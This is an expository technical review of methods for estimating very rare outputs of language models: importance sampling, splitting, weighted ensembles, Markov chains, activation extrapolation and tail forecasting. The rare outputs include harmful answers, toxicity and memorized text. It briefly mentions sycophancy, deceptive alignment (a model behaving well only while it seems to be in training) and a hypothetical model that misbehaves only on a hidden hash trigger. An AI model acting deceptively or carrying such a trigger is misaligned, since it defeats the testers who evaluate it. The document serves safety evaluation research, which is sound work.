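On harmful requests, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The researchers also tested two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), on 20 leading questions each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

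The comparison provides evidence only down to about 10⁻⁴, the smallest nonzero reference value. It excludes every question for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, which biases the comparison for rarer events. If the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, there is an 18% chance that the direct samples include a harmful answer, and the reference is then at least five times too high. Otherwise, the question is excluded, and the comparison misses any overestimate from importance sampling.

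The paper nevertheless reports much smaller estimates, including 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for one request to Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one to Phi-4. These may be right, but a proposal that misses the main ways the model reaches a harmful answer would also produce estimates this low. The researchers confirmed some of their highest estimates, for reworded requests, by direct sampling, but this does not check the lowest ones.

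### A proposal trained for each event

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a separate proposal for each event by adjusting a small set of parameters added to the original model. If the event's probability is 10⁻⁹, the roughly 38,000 outputs used in training would almost never include it at first, so the method trains on a surrogate score that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely. When the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the output, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all positions. A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities keeps the proposal from producing the event in only a few easy ways, and the penalty grows automatically when the importance weights become too uneven.

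The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For GPT-2 Small, with 50-token outputs and event probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 draws to come within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method was still about 950 times more efficient. With only 128 draws, 95% of runs typically came within a factor of 15 of the true value for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

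Training makes the method a poor choice for more common events, as the results for groups of three words in ten-token outputs show.

| Words required | Probability | Draws, direct | Draws, trained proposal | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.44× |
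| "the", "was", "village", in order | 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.55× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35.3× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11.3× |

The last row also shows that the trained proposal needed more than three times as many draws when the words could appear in any order, because it had to cover six orders instead of one. This happened even though allowing any order makes the event about three times as common, which should make it easier to estimate.

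### Reference values from first appearances

Yang and colleagues could check their estimates down to 10⁻⁹ because of a shortcut for single tokens. If a token v appears in an output, it must appear for the first time at exactly one position. The chance that it appears at all is therefore the sum, over all positions, of the chance that its first appearance is there. To estimate that sum, they let the original model write an ordinary output. At each position that v has not yet appeared before, they read off the probability that the model gives to v as the next token, and they add these probabilities up:

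∑ p(v | y_1, …, y_{t−1}), over every t such that v is not among y_1, …, y_{t−1}.

The average of this sum over many outputs is the probability of the event. In a three-token output where v had probabilities of 1, 4 and 2 in a billion, the sum is 7 in a billion, even though v never appeared. Every output therefore provides some information, whereas in direct sampling nearly every output counts as zero. The same outputs can also be used to make this estimate for every other token in the vocabulary.

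The precise reference value near 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "ThumbnailImage" took 1,024,000 outputs. Direct sampling would need over four trillion to match it.

The calculation of p_z also reads probabilities instead of waiting for the event to happen. It has no sampling error, because only one sequence of tokens produces the event. The first-appearance sum is very precise but not exact, because it has to sample the text before the token. However, it provides a reference value for an event that an enormous number of sequences can produce, which makes it possible to check whether an estimator has missed some of them.

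The shortcut works less well for more complicated events. When an event requires several words, an output contributes only if all but one of them have already appeared, and the standard errors for the rarest of these events rose to between 7% and 9%. For outputs that a classifier rates as profane, the researchers had to use direct sampling instead, with errors of up to 18%. p_z remains exact for memorized passages, even though they are much longer than a word.

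### Splitting a passage into stages

Splitting dates back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, according to *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). It replaces one very unlikely event with a series of more likely steps. If reaching the event means passing levels 1 to K in turn, then, as Parulekar and Liu put it in their version,

Pr(event) = ∏ Pr(reaching level k | having reached level k − 1).

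For example, a 50-token suffix of a memorized passage might have p_z = 10⁻⁶. If we split it into five equally difficult stages of ten tokens, each stage has a probability of (10⁻⁶)^(1/5), or about 0.063.

1. Start 1,000 runs from the prefix and let each write ten tokens. About 63 will match the passage.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again.
3. Let each run write the next ten tokens, and continue in this way to the end of the suffix.
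4. Multiply the five shares of runs that matched.

If the numbers of matches are 61, 66, 58, 65 and 64, the estimate is 0.061 × 0.066 × 0.058 × 0.065 × 0.064, or 9.7 × 10⁻⁷. The average share is about 0.063, so the squared relative error of each share is about (1 − 0.063)/(1,000 × 0.063), or 0.015. The five squared errors add up to about 0.074, which gives a relative standard error of about 27%. The model generates as many tokens in total as 1,000 complete outputs contain. Direct sampling would need about 13.5 million complete outputs for the same precision.

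The 27% figure is a best case because it assumes that all stages are equally difficult. Real passages often contain a surprising word or name. If one token has a probability of 10⁻⁴, then even if the rest of its stage is certain, all 1,000 runs will fail there about nine times in ten, and the estimate will be zero. Adding stages doesn't help, since a single token can't be split between them. Importance sampling avoids this problem because the proposal can make that token more likely.

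The figure also assumes that all the survivors of a stage have the same chance of eventually succeeding. This is true for a single passage, where every survivor contains exactly the same words, but rarely for harmful answers. Two partial answers that look equally promising may have very different chances of success, and many of the final outputs may continue the same few early ones.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

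Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt from molecular simulation a form of splitting that doesn't discard whole levels. The method starts with N runs, each with a weight of 1/N. At set points during writing, it sorts the partial outputs into groups and gives each group about the same number of runs. Within each group, it draws new runs at random from the old ones, in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the new runs. If a group with a total weight of 0.01 gets 100 runs, each has a weight of 0.0001. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that show the behavior.

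The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method forms the groups, because copying preserves each partial output's weight on average. Suppose a group has total weight W and receives n new runs. The method copies a partial output with weight w an average of n × w/W times, and each copy has weight W/n, so the copies' total weight averages w. The original model generates all the text, so the method doesn't require training a proposal distribution.

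Grouping does affect precision. Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often one opening led to a story that a classifier rated as toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and the reference value was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The saving in the table is the number of samples direct sampling would need for the same variance, divided by the number used. The paper reports the saving for the ensemble methods, and the values for the two proposal methods were calculated with the same formula.

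| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, grouped by internal signals, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16× |
| Ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38× |
| Ensemble, grouped at random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18× |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62× |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide partial outputs | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47× |

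Only the first grouping beat direct sampling, and not by much. In the first few sentences, a story's toxicity is a poor predictor of where the story is going, which is presumably why the model's internal signals worked better there. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation was larger than the probability itself. But this version returned zero in only about 3% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would do so in about 84%.

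The paper also reports how close each average came to the reference, with errors as low as 1%. Those figures have little meaning because both the reference and the averages are too noisy. The reference comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million samples, so its standard error is about 28%. An average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% even for the best grouping.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with 1,024 samples per estimate. For the three request categories in their main results, the average errors were 14%, 16% and 26% with the ensemble method, and 31%, 44% and 129% with Angell and colleagues' method. But in two of these categories, their version of Angell and colleagues' proposal gave harmful answers less often than the original model did (1.9% against 3.8% in one case). A proposal is meant to make the event more common, so the comparison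 provides little evidence of how well the method works when properly tuned.

Yang and colleagues also had little success using their surrogate to decide which partial outputs to copy. On ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, this method was 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the copies were concentrated on a few promising openings.

### Editing outputs step by step

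Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample outputs with a Markov chain, in which each output is a modified version of the last. At each step, they cut the current output at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors high scores on some measure. They repeat this with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores, then combine and reweight the samples to recover the original probabilities. The basic method needs only the model's outputs, so it could work on a service that hides token probabilities but lets users have the model continue a partial answer.

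The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-8M with two scores, the log-probability of the output and an index of how hard the output is to read. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than 4.2 million direct samples could detect, but there was no independent reference for checking estimates that small. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%.

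Yang and colleagues later ran the method on five token events with known probabilities. Its estimate was almost exact for an event with probability 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and it gave 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For the other three, with probabilities between 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, it never found the event and returned zero. Its standard convergence checks can look fine even in such cases. The Markov chain used the same settings for every event, so better tuning might have helped. Iterative Unalignment came within a factor of 1.6 of the true probability on all five events, with somewhat less computation. Known probabilities are useful because they reveal such failures, which nobody could have seen on Dorman and colleagues' own task.

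### Why one known passage is too easy

No published study appears to have tested importance sampling or splitting on memorized passages. The closest work is Cooper and colleagues' comparison of direct sampling with beam search. Tiwari and colleagues average a suffix's probability over random prefixes, which is ordinary sampling of prompts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checks an estimator on training text, but for a model that fills in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On 200 training examples, estimates from 1,024 patterns of hidden tokens agreed well with the results of 100,000 generations. All 200 examples had estimated probabilities above 10⁻³, so this did not test very rare events.

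The missing test would be easy to run on single passages, perhaps too easy. If the event is one known string, the ideal proposal is a program that always writes that string. Then q is 1, the weight is p_z, and one draw gives the exact answer, but only by repeating the calculation of p_z. A method that is given the target can come close to this by training its proposal to recite the passage. Since only one string counts as the event, the proposal can't miss part of it, and χ² is always zero.

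Knowing the passage also helps with splitting, because we can check at every token whether a run still matches it. But no such perfect measure of progress exists for harmful answers.

A good score on one known passage therefore doesn't show that an estimator can find all the routes to a harmful answer. The test is still useful for catching mistakes, and a method that fails it can't be trusted on harder cases. For example, the estimates won't match p_z if the proposal and the original model use different temperatures, or if the program computes some token ratios wrongly.

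### Making the test harder

One remedy is to use events that more than one output can satisfy. For the *Gatsby* passage on Llama 1 13B, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, but it and two near copies have a combined probability of 0.358. If the event includes near copies, a proposal that produces only the exact words would usually give an estimate too low by at least a factor of 2.5. That event is too common to need a special estimator, but the same test would work for rarer passages. With top-k sampling and one substitution allowed, the tester can sum the probabilities of all the possible copies to get an exact reference value.

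Near copies resemble each other, so a tester might also want routes that have little in common. Many memorized texts share an opening, such as a standard license header or the words "Chapter One". The tester could collect a few hundred different continuations of one such opening and define the event as producing any of them. As long as no continuation on the list begins with another, the probability of the event is the sum of their probabilities, each of which takes one pass to compute. If an estimator missed half of this total, the tester would see that its estimate was too low by a factor of two.

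The other remedy is to hide the target from the estimator while still giving it the sort of information it would have about harmful behavior. For example, the tester could use one set of passages to build a proposal that recites training text more readily, then apply it to passages from other documents. Angell and colleagues' method similarly applies one proposal to many questions. Hiding the target completely would be less fair. If the only feedback were whether each output matched, the method would need about a million outputs to find a passage with a p_z of 10⁻⁶ even once, and it would have nothing to learn from until then.

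If the general proposal raises the chance of a hidden passage from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the error formula gives a 10% standard error after about a million draws. That is a hundred times fewer than direct sampling needs, but far more than a proposal trained to recite the passage would need. If the proposal makes the passage less likely, the estimator will do worse than direct sampling, and the tester will see this.

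Yang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with ordinary words. They trained a proposal to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability of events that also required other words or accepted other words instead. The error was lowest when the event matched the training target and grew as the event differed more from that target. Memorized passages would allow the same experiment with longer text and a known answer for every passage.

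Weighted ensemble sampling has a practical advantage: its samples come from the original model and don't depend on how the event is defined, so they can be reused if the definition changes. After a run, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event almost seven times as common, and reused the old samples. The ensemble estimates were off by between 1% and 14%, while those from the two proposal methods were about 60% too low. On memorized text, a tester could score one run against the exact passage, then again with one, two or five edits allowed, to see how many edits it takes before the estimates begin to fail.

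## Estimating how often random prompts trigger a rare output

The methods for a fixed prompt ask how often a model's random choices lead to a rare output. Wu and Hilton turn the problem around. Their prompts are random, and the model always picks its top token, so a given prompt either triggers the output every time or never does. Low-probability estimation, as they call it, asks how often a random prompt triggers it:

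μ = Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

Here D is a stated distribution of prompts, M(x) is the token the model ranks highest after prompt x, and t is the target token. The general definition allows any property of the output that a program can check.

Both researchers were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests that solving this problem could help reduce worst-case behavior, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training. Testers would use a prompt distribution so wide that every prompt the model might receive in use has a nonzero probability. An accurate estimate would then reveal a failure that no tester had triggered. The definition of failure would have to be strict enough that the model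 could never satisfy it by accident.

### The test

Wu and Hilton's models are transformers, the standard design for language models, with only one, two or four layers. The eight prompt distributions include strings of hexadecimal digits, Python code that ends in a colon, English words, Spanish words, and a pattern that begins like "A for American R for Return". Prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long. Apart from a few fixed tokens, every token is drawn independently, so the English prompts are strings of unrelated words.

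For each distribution and model, the researchers picked 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on 2³² random prompts. The exceptions were the hexadecimal prompts on the two larger models, which had only 159 and 135 suitable targets. Each estimator could make roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling has a 48% chance of seeing a target with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a less than 1% chance for a target with probability 10⁻⁷.

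### Searching for prompts that trigger the target

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to prompts. Here p(x) is the probability of a prompt x under D, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal distribution.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token frequencies at each position:

1. Draw 256 prompts from the current q, which starts out equal to p.
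2. Use the model's gradients to estimate, for every position and every possible token, how much the target's score would rise if that token stood there. A gradient is the slope of an output with respect to an input, and one backward pass through the model gives all the slopes for a prompt.
3. Make helpful tokens more likely. The new probability of token v at position i is proportional to p_i(v) × exp(s_i(v)/T), where s_i(v) is the average slope and T controls how strong the change is.
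4. Compute the importance sampling estimate for the batch, repeat the process for 256 batches, and average the estimates.

ITGIS treats each token position separately, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens. If a model produced the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt were the same, no single token would appear to make the target more likely.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts instead. Its q(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's score after prompt x. There is no direct way to sample from q, so the method takes a random walk through the space of prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q(x) in the long run. It discards the first third of the walk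 and weights the hits in the rest. The weights also depend on the constant that makes q sum to 1, which the method estimates from the same walk.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

A search that never finds a triggering prompt gives an estimate of zero. The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find one. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally. In these models, the last 512 activations determine every token's score, so the target token scores highest whenever they fall in a certain region. Activation extrapolation records these activations for ordinary random prompts, then estimates how much of their distribution lies in that region.

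Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline that uses only the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and treats that gap as normally distributed. If the gap averaged −12 with a standard deviation of 2, it would have to be six standard deviations above average to reach zero, the point at which the target has the highest score. The probability of that is about 10⁻⁹. In practice, the researchers used a similar curve with four constants fitted to the known probabilities.

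Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is more ambitious:

1. Run 65,536 random prompts and record the final activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that they have the same spread in every direction and no correlations.
3. Find the direction from the average activation to the nearest point where the target wins.
4. Split each activation into its component along that direction and the remainder.
5. Pair every component with every remainder, including those from different prompts. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the share in which the target wins is the estimate.

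For each remainder, the components that make the target win form a single interval, so the method can count them by sorting the components instead of checking the pairs one by one.

QLD saves more samples when the two parts contribute more evenly to the event. In a simplified model of an event with probability 10⁻⁸, it needs about 10⁴ samples if both parts contribute equally and about 28,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other. If one part alone decides the outcome, QLD needs 10⁸, as many as direct sampling. The method also assumes that the two parts are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

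### Why search did better

These are the average Itakura–Saito losses over the eight distributions, after the affine correction (lower is better).

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on every model, and GLD hardly improved on a constant estimate. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which its slopes can't capture. These results are averages, and the losses differed widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for the "A for American" pattern and ITGIS had 2.30, but for Spanish words ITGIS did better, with a loss of 1.66 to MHIS's 2.19.

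The setting suited search methods because gradients are a good guide to what a very small model will do, and independent tokens make p(x) easy to calculate. QLD's independence assumption limited its performance. With many more samples, its loss fell at first, then leveled off above the losses of the search methods.

The affine correction also helped the search methods by hiding their estimates of zero. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, both search methods came last on all three models, even under the symmetric loss.

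Search may also work less well on larger models. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues sped up MHIS by adding a quick test that rejects poor changes before the full model runs. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, however, both the original and the faster version gave estimates that were far from the reference values and tended to be too low. The researchers suspect that with 2¹⁶ model calls the walk rarely reaches triggering prompts.

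Wu and Hilton also describe a case where search can't work at all. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. This standard function turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen hash. Search would find nothing, but the probability of any particular output is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random. Similarly, a model that misbehaved only when the hash of its prompt began with 40 particular bits would have a failure rate of about 10⁻¹², and search could do no better than trying prompts at random.

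The example proves that a failure rate can sometimes be estimated well without observing a failure, but not that extrapolation works on trained models, where nobody knows in advance which parts of the computation can safely be treated as independent. Wu and Hilton still have a practical reason to work on extrapolation, because a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With a search method, this amounts to adversarial training, which means finding bad prompts and training on them. With an extrapolation method, training could reduce failures that no search had found.

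### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, also works on the final activations, but it uses splitting instead of recombining two parts:

1. Describe the rescaled activations with a fitted distribution. The researchers use a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one, for each coordinate separately.
2. Start with 2,000 recorded activations and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
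3. Set a level that about 40% of the activations reach. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move every activation through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution but never fall below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher levels until the target wins, then multiply the shares that survived.

Each level multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods, so comparing its scores with theirs does not control for running time.

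Separating the hexadecimal prompts from the other seven distributions explains why GA-AMLS beat QLD only narrowly on the two-layer model under the symmetric loss:

| Model | GA-AMLS, hexadecimal | QLD, hexadecimal | GA-AMLS, other seven | QLD, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 35.4 | 53.3 | 14.7 | 69.3 |
| 2 layers | 272.6 | 66.2 | 19.1 | 51.9 |
| 4 layers | 133.8 | 45.9 | 12.4 | 47.2 |

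On hexadecimal prompts, GA-AMLS was much worse than QLD for the two larger models, because some of its estimates were far too low. On the other seven distributions, it was clearly better at every model size.

The likely cause is the fitted distribution. GA-AMLS estimates how often activations drawn from that distribution would make the model output the target, and real prompts may produce extreme activations more or less often than the fit implies. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model, counting estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. They found none with the heaviest tails they tried, one with their standard setting, six with lighter tails, and 11 with a normal distribution. The same changes made little difference for English words or Python code. Whether an estimate is usable can therefore depend on the shape of the tails, the part of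 the distribution that ordinary samples give the least information about.

Repeating the estimate would not reveal the error. Over five runs on the same target, GA-AMLS estimates typically varied by no more than a tenth of an order of magnitude, while the errors varied between targets by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The method may also find extreme activations that no real prompt would produce.

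### Models that reveal only their answers

All of these methods need access to a model's internals, but RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and responses. To get a prompt distribution with known properties, it draws 200 random numbers and turns them into 40 vectors with a fixed transformation. These vectors resemble the ones that a small open model, the surrogate, uses to represent tokens. RareTrap replaces each vector with the surrogate's nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. The process does nothing to make the prompts meaningful or grammatical.

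It then applies splitting to the random numbers. In one experiment, the rare event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Qwen3-14B, an open model that also served as its own surrogate. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 440 tokens. RareTrap made small changes to the prompts that produced them to get a second set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth had at least 645 tokens. In a third set, built from that longest tenth, 33.1% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.00331, from 2,800 model calls.

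With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model, estimates for the same event ranged from 0.0013 to 1 across ten open models. The method also worked on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. At the highest reasoning settings tested, the estimates were 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often users would see such responses, because hardly anyone writes prompts like these. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. The estimates can also vary greatly with the surrogate and the prompt length. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 0.545 when the model was its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimate for Qwen3-14B was 0.010 with 20-token prompts and 0.00086 with 80-token prompts.

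These estimates can all be correct, because each describes a different set of prompts. RareTrap therefore calls them reference measures for comparing models, not forecasts of behavior in use. The estimates agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases checked, and RareTrap claims accuracy only in the range those cases cover.

### Failures that come from a few prompts

The difficulty of these estimates depends on how evenly failures are spread across the prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this with templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. They ran three models on every version, stored 16 to 40 answers to each, and counted a failure when a majority vote among answers drawn from those stored was wrong.

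The failures were heavily concentrated at particular values in the problem templates. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, about 82% of failures on a problem about a juggler's golf balls occurred when two sevenths of the balls were blue. For the two other models, single values in other templates accounted for 86% and 81% of failures.

Kim and colleagues took advantage of this by using the cross-entropy method, an established way to build a proposal for importance sampling. It starts with all values equally likely, draws some problems, and raises the probability of the values that appear in the failures. After several rounds, the proposal produces mostly difficult problems. The researchers mix in some draws from the original distribution so that no weight can become too large. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model calls than direct sampling for the same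 precision. Savings were often smaller. For one model and template, they grew from 3.7 to 16.4 times as the vote went from 4 answers to 16, because more votes remove accidental errors and leave the failures more concentrated.

Most failure rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The finite set of prompts is worth copying because a tester can run all of them and get a reference value without sampling prompts.

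### The same test with memorized text

A passage of training text can play the part of the target token. Let s be a fixed passage, such as a 50-token suffix, and let x be a prompt from a stated distribution. The quantity of interest is the average chance that the model continues with s:

μ = E[Pr(s | x)].

The tester draws N prompts, uses teacher forcing to compute the passage's probability after each one, and averages the results. This is the p_z calculation run at temperature 1 without top-k, with the drawn prompts replacing the true prefix.

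Suppose four prompts give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 30 in a billion, for an average of about 8 in a billion. Direct sampling with the same four prompts would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. As in Yang and colleagues' calculation for single tokens, every prompt contributes information even when the model reproduces nothing. However, one prompt accounts for 92% of the total here.

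The relative standard error of the average is

√((E[Pr(s | x)²] / μ² − 1) / N).

Direct sampling with one output per prompt has μ in place of E[Pr(s | x)²]. Since a probability is never smaller than its square, averaging is never less precise than direct sampling. The size of the gain depends on how the probability is spread over prompts. In each of these cases μ is 10⁻⁶:

| Chance of the passage after each prompt | Prompts for a 10% error, direct sampling | Prompts for a 10% error, averaging |
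|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for half, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for half | 10⁸ | 25 |
| 0.1 for one in 100,000, practically zero for the rest | 10⁸ | 10⁷ |
| 1 for one in a million, zero for the rest | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

The middle case is the most misleading. If all the other prompts give a probability of 10⁻⁹, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing every important one. The estimate is then 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low, and the sampled values are all identical, so their spread gives no sign of the error.

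Rare prompts can dominate the average probability even without such a sharp divide. Suppose that the natural logarithm of the passage's probability is normally distributed over prompts, with a mean of −30 and a standard deviation of 4. The average probability is then about 3,000 times the median, and half of it comes from the 1 in 31,600 prompts that make the passage most likely. The probabilities for memorized text may well be at least this uneven, because a passage is usually far more likely after its true prefix, or something close to it, than after unrelated text.

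### Getting a reference value for the average

The probability after each prompt is exact, but an average over a sample of prompts is still an estimate. A tester who wants an exact average can use templates, as Kim and colleagues did. A template might combine part of the true prefix with a name, date and opening phrase that vary. If it had 100,000 versions, computing the passage's probability after every one would take about 25 minutes at the speed that the study of books reached with Pythia 1B. The tester could then give an estimator a budget of 1,000 prompts and compare its estimate with the exact average.

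If the prompt distribution is too large for that, the tester can plant a prompt with a known effect. For example, the tester could use the true prefix with probability 10⁻⁵ and an ordinary random prompt the rest of the time. If p_z is 0.1, the average must be at least 10⁻⁶, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would prove that the method missed the planted prompt. The tester can make the planted prompt as rare as necessary, or plant several unrelated ones to see how many a search finds.

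Wu and Hilton's methods would need some changes. MHIS could use the log-probability of the whole passage in place of the target token's score. With T set to 1, its walk would visit prompts in proportion to p(x) × Pr(s | x), which is the ideal proposal. The difficulty is that the constant that makes these products add up to 1 is μ itself. The formula that MHIS uses for the constant becomes

μ = 1 / E_q[1 / Pr(s | x)],

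where E_q is the average over the walk. In the treacherous case above, only about one step in 1,000 should land on an ordinary prompt, but those few steps determine the answer. A walk that never left the high-probability prompts would give an estimate of 0.1, which is 100,000 times too high. The plain average fails in the opposite direction, so a large gap between the two would be a useful warning.

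QLD would be harder to adapt, because one set of final activations determines only the next token, not a 50-token passage. The simpler idea behind GLD is easier to adapt. A tester could fit a normal curve to the log-probabilities from 1,000 prompts and calculate the average probability from the curve. In the example with a mean of −30, this estimate would typically be within a factor of about 1.5 of the true value if the log-probabilities were normal. A planted prefix would break that assumption, and the tester could measure the resulting error by comparing the estimate with the known average.

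A tester could apply the same test to RareTrap on an open model, measuring severity by the number of matching tokens. The tester would withhold the token probabilities from the method and use them only for the reference. Under greedy decoding, which RareTrap used for open models, one pass per prompt still shows whether the model would reproduce the passage, since every token in the passage must rank first. Each prompt then counts as 0 or 1, as in Wu and Hilton's original test, so the reference loses the extra information from averaging probabilities.

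## Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it. Users may then send it millions, and the most dangerous of those will probably not be among the thousand. To extrapolate, the developer measures how the probability of a behavior varies across the tested prompts and extends that pattern to untested ones. Only the number of prompts grows. The model stays the same, unlike in forecasts of what a larger model will memorize.

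### A line through the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts, usually between 100 and 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
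3. Sort the scores. The i-th highest of m scores marks roughly the top i/m of all prompts, so i/m is an estimate of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. For a deployment with n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that 1% of prompts have a probability above 10⁻⁸ and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁶. The scores at these two thresholds are −2.913 and −2.626, so moving from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the score by 0.288. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity raises it by the same amount. Adding 0.288 to the score multiplies −ln p by 0.75, so the size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time, from 8 to 6, then 4.5, then 3.375.

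| Share of prompts above the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in a million | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 4 in 10,000. A simpler rule, in which the probability rises a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, would give 1 in 100 for the same deployment. For ten million prompts, it would give a probability of 100, which is impossible, whereas the double logarithm keeps every forecast below 1.

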